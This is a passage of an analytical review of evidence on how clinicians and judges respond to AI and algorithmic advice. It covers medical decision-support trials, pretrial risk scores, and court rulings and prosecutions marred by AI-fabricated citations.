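About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about four in ten patients answered. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was not a good guide to the quality of their care either, because those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those given only appropriate ones.

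Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and the AI's advice had not created a new danger in any of them. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain. The tool had raised several red warnings, but the clinician did not have access to it and could not see them. The other was an infant for whom the tool had recommended oxygen, but nobody could establish whether the clinician saw the warning. In both cases, the possible harm came from the clinician not receiving or not following good advice.

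### The same tool in a randomised trial of patient outcomes

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured how the same tool affected patients. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers worked with or without the tool, according to random assignment. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group.

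After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit or a large increase in short-term failures is therefore unlikely, but the trial was too small to detect rare serious harm.

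The AI group's advantage was again clearer in the written notes than in patient outcomes. Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in that group's notes. But about 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so better decisions may have had little chance to improve outcomes within two weeks. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, can take years to cause harm.

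In the trial, an expert panel also examined 1,000 of the tool's outputs that had triggered red alerts, the most urgent kind. It judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, so they must have departed at least partly from more than 700 sound recommendations. In this clinic network, clinicians failed to use good advice much more often than they followed bad advice.

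*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes another trial, which tested a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists and looked for signs that doctors copied from it. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor can adopt one wrong idea without changing the notes much overall.

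### Better on paper, not at the bedside

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers in Kano, Nigeria, write a care plan, read a language model's comments and revise the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided treatment and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The ratings therefore did not rely on the notes alone. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, which gave them a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

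The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters. But the physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the figure was less than one percentage point lower for the plans revised with the model's help. The revised plans included fewer malaria tests that would come back negative, but more such tests for the other two conditions. Testing under these plans did not find significantly more disease.

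Academic physicians who later read the notes for a selected group of 59 patients judged that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found a drop of under four points, which was not statistically significant. The academics may have been better judges of long-term risks, especially from high blood pressure, but the on-site physicians had met the patients and knew things that the notes left out. Either way, the gap is a reason for caution about the improvements in Nairobi, where reviewers also worked from notes.

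The most worrying result is that health workers were poor at separating good advice from bad. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

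The physician's plan is not a perfect standard, and the workers said that outside the study they would have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor. Even so, many people hope AI will help most in this setting, where the person reviewing the advice has the least knowledge to check it.

### From planted errors to everyday ones

Half of the recommendations in one group of the Pakistani trial contained an error, as did 30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch's mammography experiment. But the panel in Nairobi found a problem with only 4.2% of red alerts. If each of those flawed alerts lowered a clinician's score by 28 points, twice the adjusted gap in Pakistan, the average loss across all red alerts would be just under 1.2 points. The benefits of the sound alerts could easily outweigh that loss.

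This calculation is only a rough guide because it leaves out problems that the tool failed to flag, and because clinicians who rarely see an error may check less carefully than participants in an experiment. The error rate also depends on who judges the advice. In Nairobi, experts reading records approved of more than nine in ten red alerts. In Kano, much of the advice was wrong when compared with the judgment of a physician who had seen the patient. The two tools had different instructions and users, so the studies do not contradict each other, but neither result can be generalized to all medical AI.

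Breast screening provides the best evidence that a tool can help despite its mistakes. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. If AI had caused radiologists to miss many cancers, more cancers should have caused symptoms before the next screening. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's criterion for being no worse than the standard method. Radiologists can therefore find more cancers with a good tool even if bad suggestions can mislead them in experiments. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

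Ordinary errors sometimes reach patients, and did so before language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the mistaken reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. The clinicians caught a far larger share of errors than the radiologists in the mammography experiment did, but unnecessary blood thinners can cause serious bleeding.

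### Skill loss after using AI

Clinicians who rely on a tool may become worse at working without it, and therefore less able to notice its mistakes. The main direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They looked only at procedures performed without the AI, in the three months before and after its introduction.

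Sánchez reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Critics mainly dispute what caused the fall in detection. The clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors might have found less because they were tired or hurried. Sánchez adds that the patients may have differed between the periods and that detection may vary with the season or follow a longer trend. A comparison with similar centres that had not adopted AI would help rule out some of these explanations. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts.

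If the loss is real, its importance depends on how often doctors have to work without AI. In a separate randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, a larger change than the fall in Poland. A hospital whose AI is always available might therefore still detect more growths than it did before adopting it. The loss would matter most during a system failure, after a doctor moved to a clinic without AI, or when the AI missed a growth.

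Penda's results suggest the opposite. During the study, the share of visits in which the AI's first check gave a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret the drop as clinicians learning to avoid problems before the software flagged them. But the AI based its warnings on the clinicians' notes, so clinicians may partly have learned what to write to avoid a warning. The study did not test how they performed after the tool was taken away.

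## Do risk scores and recommendations change what judges decide?

Studies consistently find that judges take some notice of risk scores but often depart from them. Results conflict on whether judges or the scores predict better. To assess whether judges use the scores well, researchers have to estimate what detained people would have done, because a person in jail has no chance to miss a court date or commit a crime outside.

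### From a criminal record to suggested terms

Court staff calculate the Public Safety Assessment's scores by adding up points for nine factors, which include age but not race or gender. The developers derived the points from a regression, a statistical method that measures how strongly each factor is associated with later misconduct. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that they used about 750,000 observations. They appear to have rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easier, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judging.

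The rule that turns the scores into suggested terms of release is a local choice. Dane County's rule also reflected state law, community values and available resources, so another county could recommend different terms for the same scores.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces all 12 questions from an older risk assessment tool used in Kentucky. The table applies them to an invented defendant to show how the score is calculated.

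| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Charged with a new offence while another case was pending | 7 |
| Earlier misdemeanour convictions | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Total | 13 |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, so this defendant, with 13 points, was rated moderate. One missed court date for a traffic offence would have raised the rating to high. Judges heard only the risk level, so they could not tell a score of 13 from a score of 6.

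These tools are much simpler than the term "AI" suggests, and they predict only moderately well. Researchers often measure their performance by the AUC, the chance that someone who went on to miss court or be arrested had a higher score than someone who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the Public Safety Assessment. Even at 0.73, a tool gives the higher score to the wrong person in about one in four of these comparisons.

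### The same predictions with a recommendation added

Courts usually introduce scores and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which of them changed judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. It used the tool described above from March 2011 to June 2013, and a law that took effect on June 8, 2011, added a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. There was no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Both before and after the law, judges decided by phone in a few minutes. They could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

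The legislature was asking for a large change. About 90% of defendants qualified for the recommendation, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. Albright calculates that matching what judges were already doing would have required limiting the recommendation to scores below 4 instead of below 14.

Albright compared about 131,000 decisions from before and after the law. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half. This may overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional.

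To separate the two changes, Albright looked at defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because "moderate" sounded better than "high". The law therefore widened it by 6.2 points, but some of that increase could have come from judges starting to use risk levels they had previously ignored. At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not, the gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. Albright inferred from this that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points from a base of 16%, an increase of 30–40%.

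Like McLaughlin and Spiess, Albright argues that a recommendation changes what a decision costs the judge. In Kentucky, it made a lenient mistake less costly. Let *p* be the chance that a released defendant misses court or is arrested, and *B* the blame that the judge would then face. Let *d* be the chance that requiring money keeps the defendant in jail, and *J* the cost that the judge attaches to jailing someone. In a simplified version of Albright's model, the judge requires money when

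*pB* > *dJ*

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *d* is 0.5 and *J* is 1. If *B* is 3, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.5, so the judge requires money. If the judge can point to the legislature's recommendation and *B* falls to 2, the left side is 0.4, so the judge releases the defendant without requiring money.

Two further findings fit the explanation that judges fear blame. Among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, judges learned almost nothing new from the label "low risk", yet the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.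 However, the Kentucky judges may have felt that they should respect the legislature's wishes, which would produce the same pattern.

More lenient bail decisions do not necessarily reduce the number of people in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms built on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Albright measured whether judges initially required money bail, but some defendants who avoided that requirement would have paid it and gone home anyway.

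### How good are judges' overrides?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Defendants were released in 54% of those cases, and stayed in jail in 12% of the cases where the tool recommended release.

To judge these overrides, the researchers had to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Cases in the city reach judges more or less at random within a shift, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The behaviour of people released by a very lenient judge therefore indicates what a strict judge's detainees would have done. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested. They drew a line through the points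 and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They then repeated the estimate for defendants with scores at or below various cut-offs.

The researchers used these estimates to compare each judge with the tool at the same level of strictness. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how the 80% with the lowest scores would have behaved. Releasing more people than the tool recommended therefore neither helped nor hurt a judge's result, which depended only on which people the judge released.

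On average, judges did worse than the tool. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than random selection, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to reliably identify the best ones, but judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second.

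The misconduct rate was 15.9% among released defendants and an estimated 14.7% among all defendants, so the city could have lowered the rate by releasing everyone. But the number of incidents would have risen from about 13 per 100 defendants (15.9% of the 83 released) to almost 15.

The better judges seemed to make better use of information that the tool left out, and they did not override it less often. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference.

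Arrests and missed hearings are a reasonable measure of these judges' decisions, even if judges care about more, because the law in this city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when the researchers gave greater weight to more harmful offences. A stronger reason for caution is that the judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that often lasted less than five minutes. Judges who listen to a lawyer's argument may have better reasons for their overrides.

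### The randomised trial in Dane County

The Dane County trial provides a more direct test, because it randomised whether the judge saw the printout. In their first analysis, of 1,891 cases, Imai and colleagues found that providing the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) later compared each decision with the assessment's recommendation, including in cases where the judge had not seen it. In the table below, a signature bond is a written promise to return to court that requires no payment.

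| Judge's decision compared with the recommendation | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| More lenient (signature bond instead of cash bail) | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Stricter (cash bail instead of signature bond) | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it, and seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The recommendation may matter most when the judge is undecided. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, in which the prosecutor wanted $300 in cash. The official called it "a close call" and followed the assessment, which favoured a signature bond.

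Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy. They could measure this without knowing how every detained person would have behaved, because random assignment should give both groups the same share of people who would offend if released. If more people in one group received a signature bond and then offended, the judge must have required cash from fewer people in that group who would have offended if released.

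Following the assessment in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge alone was clearly better for anyone who considers unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime. For lower ratios, the data did not show which was better. Llama 3, a language model that is now old, also did worse than the judge.

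The trial's final report, summarised in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found somewhat larger effects in certain cases. Among arrestees with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. But new crimes followed in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

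Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the scores separated risky from safe arrestees poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for failing to appear missed court only modestly more often than others. Second, bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees. If that is right, bail decisions based on even a perfect score could prevent few crimes or missed hearings, though they could still spare people needless cash bail.

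The trial and the mid-Atlantic study tested different things, so their seemingly contradictory results can both be right. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the assessment's actual recommendations, including how strict they were. Angelova and colleagues examined only how well the tool ranked defendants. A tool can rank people better than most judges do and still recommend cash bail too often if its threshold is too low. The studies also involved different tools and hearings, so neither result establishes how judges elsewhere compare with the scores they receive.

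### What more compliance would do

Judges in the same system can use a risk assessment tool very differently. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), found that when the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from it often penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did. The researchers could not explain half of the variation from what they knew about the judges.

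Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did, yet reoffending was no higher among the defendants assigned to them. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the less compliant judges followed the tool more often, more people would be released without harming public safety. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, also released more defendants after its reforms without an increase in missed hearings or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, but the county changed other policies at the same time.

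The RAND result concerns recommendations to release. It does not show that judges should also follow recommendations to detain, which the Dane County findings give more reason to worry about.

### Race in the scores and in the overrides

Leaving race out of a score does not make it neutral. Past arrests and convictions partly reflect where police patrol and how courts have treated people. Black defendants in US data also tend to be younger, and youth usually raises the score.

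Even an accurate risk score can wrongly label people as high-risk more often in one group than in another. Suppose that people labeled high-risk have a 50% chance of rearrest and people labeled low-risk have a 20% chance, whatever their race. In one group of 100 people, 60 get the high-risk label, and in another group of 100, only 20 do. Of the people who would not be rearrested, 30 out of 62 in the first group have a high-risk label, or 48%, compared with 10 out of 74 in the second, or 14%. Much of the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial instrument that ProPublica accused of racial bias in 2016, was about whether it matters more for a label to mean the same chance of rearrest in each group or for these error rates to be equal.

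Judges' responses to risk tools can widen or narrow racial gaps. Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants with the same underlying risk of misconduct and found that about a third of judges released the two groups at more equal rates than the tool would have. Judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to be fairer. In the RAND study, racial gaps in detention shrank as judges followed the recommendations more often. In Kentucky, by contrast, a pretrial tool increased racial disparities in release, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Judges there may have responded differently to the same advice depending on the defendant's race, as Green and Chen's participants did.

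### Too much deference or too little?

Critics of risk scores fear that judges will treat a biased number as science. Pilar Weiss, director of the advocacy group Community Justice Exchange, told The Intercept (2020) that the scores are "flawed, racist, classist tools" that decide who goes free. Supporters answer that unaided judges are also biased and inconsistent, and that a useful tool can't reduce detention if judges ignore it. The disagreement is partly about what would replace the score, because rejecting a flawed score can still make decisions worse if a judge's own instincts are less accurate and more biased.

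Judges do not always follow recommendations. They departed from them in 18% of cases in the mid-Atlantic city and in about a quarter of the Dane County cases where they saw the printout. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that these aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The Kentucky result shows that a recommendation can have a larger effect when it protects judges from political criticism.

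Whether a tool recommends release or detention probably matters more than how much judges defer to it overall. As McKay explains, a judge's mistake becomes visible only if a released defendant does something wrong, since nobody can observe that a jailed person would have been harmless. Judges therefore already have a reason to be harsh. A recommendation to release works against that pressure, while a recommendation to detain adds to it. In American bail hearings, judges seem to reject good advice to release more often than they blindly follow bad advice, but a mistaken recommendation to detain is much less likely to be discovered. Forcing judges to comply would prevent the minority who outperform the tool from correctly overriding it.

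### *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the sentencing judge had seen a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. He argued that he could not check the report's accuracy because its maker kept the formula secret, and that the court had judged him partly on other people's behaviour. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider such scores, provided that a score was not the deciding factor. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn judges that the formula is secret, that the score relies on group data, and that there is concern such tools may rate minority offenders too high.

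The rule would stop a judge from basing a sentence on the score alone, but it is poorly suited to detecting smaller influences. Near the cut-off in Kentucky, the recommendation changed about one decision in 20. In any of those cases, the judge could have sincerely given a reason unrelated to the tool, such as a steady job or a minor charge. Neither the judge nor an appeal court could have known that the decision would have been different without the recommendation. The warnings have a similar weakness, because a judge who reads that a score may overstate the risk for minority offenders still does not know whether it does so for this defendant, or by how much.

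## What happens when judges use language models to research and draft?

Unlike a risk score, a language model can draft the ruling itself, including the facts, precedents and reasons. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued rulings containing false quotations after their staff had used AI. Each judge withdrew the ruling only after a party's lawyers complained.

### The Mississippi order

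In 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Teachers, students and others sued, and on July 20 District Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law while the court considers a longer-lasting order. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that an appeals court later found that the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two officials in roles in which nobody had sued them. The court also found that the order stated, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law, quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, including "critical race theory", and cited sworn declarations from four people who may not exist.

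The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later, and the court replaced the order. Wingate at first declined to say how the errors arose. According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, he relied on a rule that lets judges correct clerical mistakes. He explained the errors in October 2025, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked him to. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket" (the official list of filings in a case). Someone then posted this early draft before it went through the usual review.

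That account explains the first order but not the corrected one, which still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of another appeals court. News From The States reported that Mississippi Today's reporters searched for the case and could not find it, and the appeals court found that it does not exist. Wingate's chambers therefore reissued the order after a specific warning and still missed a false citation that journalists could check with a search. Wingate's letter does not mention the citation.

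On October 22, 2026, the 5th Circuit Court of Appeals vacated the preliminary injunction, the longer-lasting order that Wingate had since issued, and sent the case to a different judge. The majority called the errors "extraordinarily grave". It based its decision on both the fabrications and its conclusion that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents. The third judge joined only the final paragraph, which ordered the outcome. The court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The immediate result for the people who had sued was that the state could enforce the law again, as Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*.

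The appeals court objected that Wingate had backdated the corrected order to July 20 and replaced the original without explanation. Wingate wrote that the docket did record the replacement, and that he removed the original so that nobody would cite it. Removing it still made the errors harder to examine. The appeals judges could read the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

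### The withdrawn opinion in New Jersey

The other case was a securities suit against CorMedix, in which District Judge Julien Neals issued an opinion on June 30, 2025. Grassley (2025) lists the errors that the defendants' lawyers reported on July 22. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they denied making and that did not appear in the cited sources. It also attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and described motions to dismiss as denied when other courts had granted them.

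Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and issued a new one in August. Neals (2025) later explained that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Neals had banned such use, but only verbally. As in Mississippi, the court had published an early draft without the normal review.

Grassley complained that the August opinion did not mention the withdrawn one, but Neals pointed out that a footnote acknowledged the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". The footnote does not mention AI, so a reader of the August opinion would not learn why the draft was wrong.

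### Why a draft is harder to check than a score

Both judges blamed the skipped review, and a careful review probably would have caught the worst mistakes. But the judge's signature is the final check in any chambers, and that check also failed. A judge who had compared the first page of the Mississippi order with the complaint could have seen that the order named the wrong plaintiffs.

Checking a score mostly means confirming a few inputs, such as a defendant's past convictions. A draft can contain a hundred statements, and some kinds of error take much more work to find than others.

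| Error in a draft | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | *Cousins*, in the Mississippi order | Search for the citation |
| An invented quotation | Phrases attributed to House Bill 1193 | Open the source and look for the words |
| A real case with the wrong outcome | Motions that the CorMedix opinion wrongly reported as denied | Read the decision |
| A false fact about the lawsuit | The 11 extra plaintiffs | Compare the draft with the court file |
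| A missing argument | A party's best point, left out of a summary | Read what the parties filed |

Even a low error rate adds up over a long document. Perplexity told FedScoop that its tool had been 1.84% inaccurate on the day of its reply, and advised users to check its work. Suppose each of 100 statements in a draft had that chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error would be

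1 − (1 − 0.0184)^100 ≈ 84%

If a reviewer caught nine in ten errors, the chance of missing at least one would still be about 17%. This is only an illustration, since Perplexity's figure may not apply to legal drafting and errors tend to cluster. But it shows why a clerk who checks a few statements and finds them correct has learned little about the rest.

The citations in a draft are easier to check than a risk score, because anyone with access to a law library can confirm that a case exists, while nobody can confirm that a particular defendant had a 30% chance of missing court. Invented cases, the most notorious AI errors in court, are therefore among the easiest to prove. A draft that cites real cases accurately but omits the strongest argument for the losing side would be much less likely to cause a scandal, and could do more to change the result.

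Reviewers also need to know what kind of mistake to expect. A judge who reads a clerk's draft may look for weak reasoning or a misread precedent, because human clerks seldom invent parties to a case. Neals's intern did not disclose using ChatGPT, so nobody reviewing the research had a reason to look for fabrications.

### When the false case comes from a lawyer

Judges who don't use AI can still receive its errors in the parties' papers. In England, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) opposed two appeals against extradition with a document that cited two nonexistent decisions. Junior counsel then copied the citations into a second document, according to the Law Gazette. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that both documents were before the court when it considered whether to allow the appeals to proceed, and that nobody noticed the false citations.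 The lawyers dropped the citations from their later written argument but did not tell the court that they were false. The errors came to light before the full hearing, and the judge found that they had not affected the outcome.

In a second CPS case, which the High Court decided on October 29, 2026, a false authority entered a prosecutor's decision before any judge saw it. In April, a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written reasons referred three times to *R v J*, a supposed Court of Appeal decision from 2024. A more senior prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers did not discover that *R v J* was nonexistent until after the CPS gave them the record in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026).

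The judgment does not mention AI. The Guardian reported in November that it understood the citation came from an AI-written answer to an internet search. The CPS said only that the error came from online legal research. The prosecutor explained that she had meant to cite a real decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the 2009 decision did not contain the principles she had stated.

The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference. Rose (2026) explains in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that they asked whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, whatever their source, and rejected the criticisms of them. This is a sensible test of whether the decision was lawful, but it cannot show whether the prosecutor would have made the same decision if her search had not produced a case that seemed to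 support it.

How often this happens is uncertain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). A British tracker that also includes suspected and disputed errors had 101 entries by November, many of them from people without lawyers. Both counts miss errors that nobody noticed and cases without published judgments. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it did not systematically track official action over AI errors in court filings.

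Opposing lawyers found the errors in the Mississippi, New Jersey and *R v J* cases. They had a motive to look because each false statement helped their opponent or supported a decision against their client. This safeguard is weaker when one side has no lawyer or when the error hurts neither side enough for anyone to investigate.

### Evidence that AI helped to write

AI can also shape the evidence. In one English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews and asked it to write a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence.

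In September 2026, an Arizona appeals court threw out a sentence of ten and a half years for manslaughter because the judge had relied on an AI-generated video that the court found unreliable, according to Bot Mutiny's *Arizona Appeals Court Vacates Sentence Because Judge Relied on AI Video* (2026). The victim's sister had played the video at the sentencing hearing. In it, a likeness of the dead man addressed the court and spoke of forgiveness. The likeness said at the start that it was "recreated through AI", so the judge knew what it was. Disclosing the use of AI can prompt a judge to check a citation, but it may do little to reduce the emotional effect of a face and a voice.

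### How many judges use these tools

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available figures for the United States, from a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use. 30% of judges said they used AI for it themselves, and about 40% said others in their chambers did. Judges used products built for lawyers more often than general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

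The low response rate makes the headline figure uncertain. The true share of sampled judges who used AI would be about 14% if none of those who did not respond used it, and about 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who are interested in AI, or comfortable admitting they use it, may have been more willing to answer.

Some judges may also use AI without counting it as AI use. Neals noted that ordinary research tools now have AI features that users cannot avoid, and the prosecutor's false case apparently came from a search-generated summary. A judge who read such a summary but never opened a chatbot could truthfully report using none of the listed tools.

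Chambers have very different rules on AI use. About a third of the judges surveyed permitted or encouraged it, 20.4% prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without formally banning it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Only about four in ten said court administrators had offered them training.

By March 2026, federal judges were trying AI for jury instructions, questions to ask at hearings and procedural histories, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). A procedural history records who sued whom and what has happened since. The Mississippi order got such facts wrong, so using AI for this task carries risk even though a procedural history decides nothing.

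None of this shows whether an AI draft changes who wins. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model's rulings were strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy for the defendant. The judges showed the opposite pattern. A judge who started from the model's draft might therefore follow precedent more strictly, or might rewrite the draft to reach the result they preferred. To find out, researchers would have to give judges a draft in a randomly chosen half of their cases, as the Dane County trial did with risk scores.

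### What courts tell judges

The US federal courts issued interim guidance on July 31, 2025, eight days after Judges Wingate and Neals withdrew their rulings. It advises judges not to delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, and to take extreme care when they use it on novel legal questions. Under the guidance, users should independently verify everything AI produces, and they remain accountable for the result. They should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure is not required.

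Under guidance revised in October 2025, judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for what they issue and generally need not disclose how they prepared a judgment. The guidance accepts AI for summarising text but recommends against using it for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify. UNESCO's 2025 *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals*, which do not bind national courts, likewise say that AI should assist judges and not replace them.

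The advice to verify everything is sound, but Wingate and Neals already required several levels of review, which were skipped in both cases. More specific procedures may help more. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and requires staff to print each cited case from a legal database and attach it. The printing requirement would have exposed *Cousins*, because staff could not have found the case to print. It would not reveal a false plaintiff, so the second clerk also needs to compare the draft with the court file. Neals has put his ban in writing, which makes the rule clear, but it still depends on interns obeying it.

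### Proposed Rule 707

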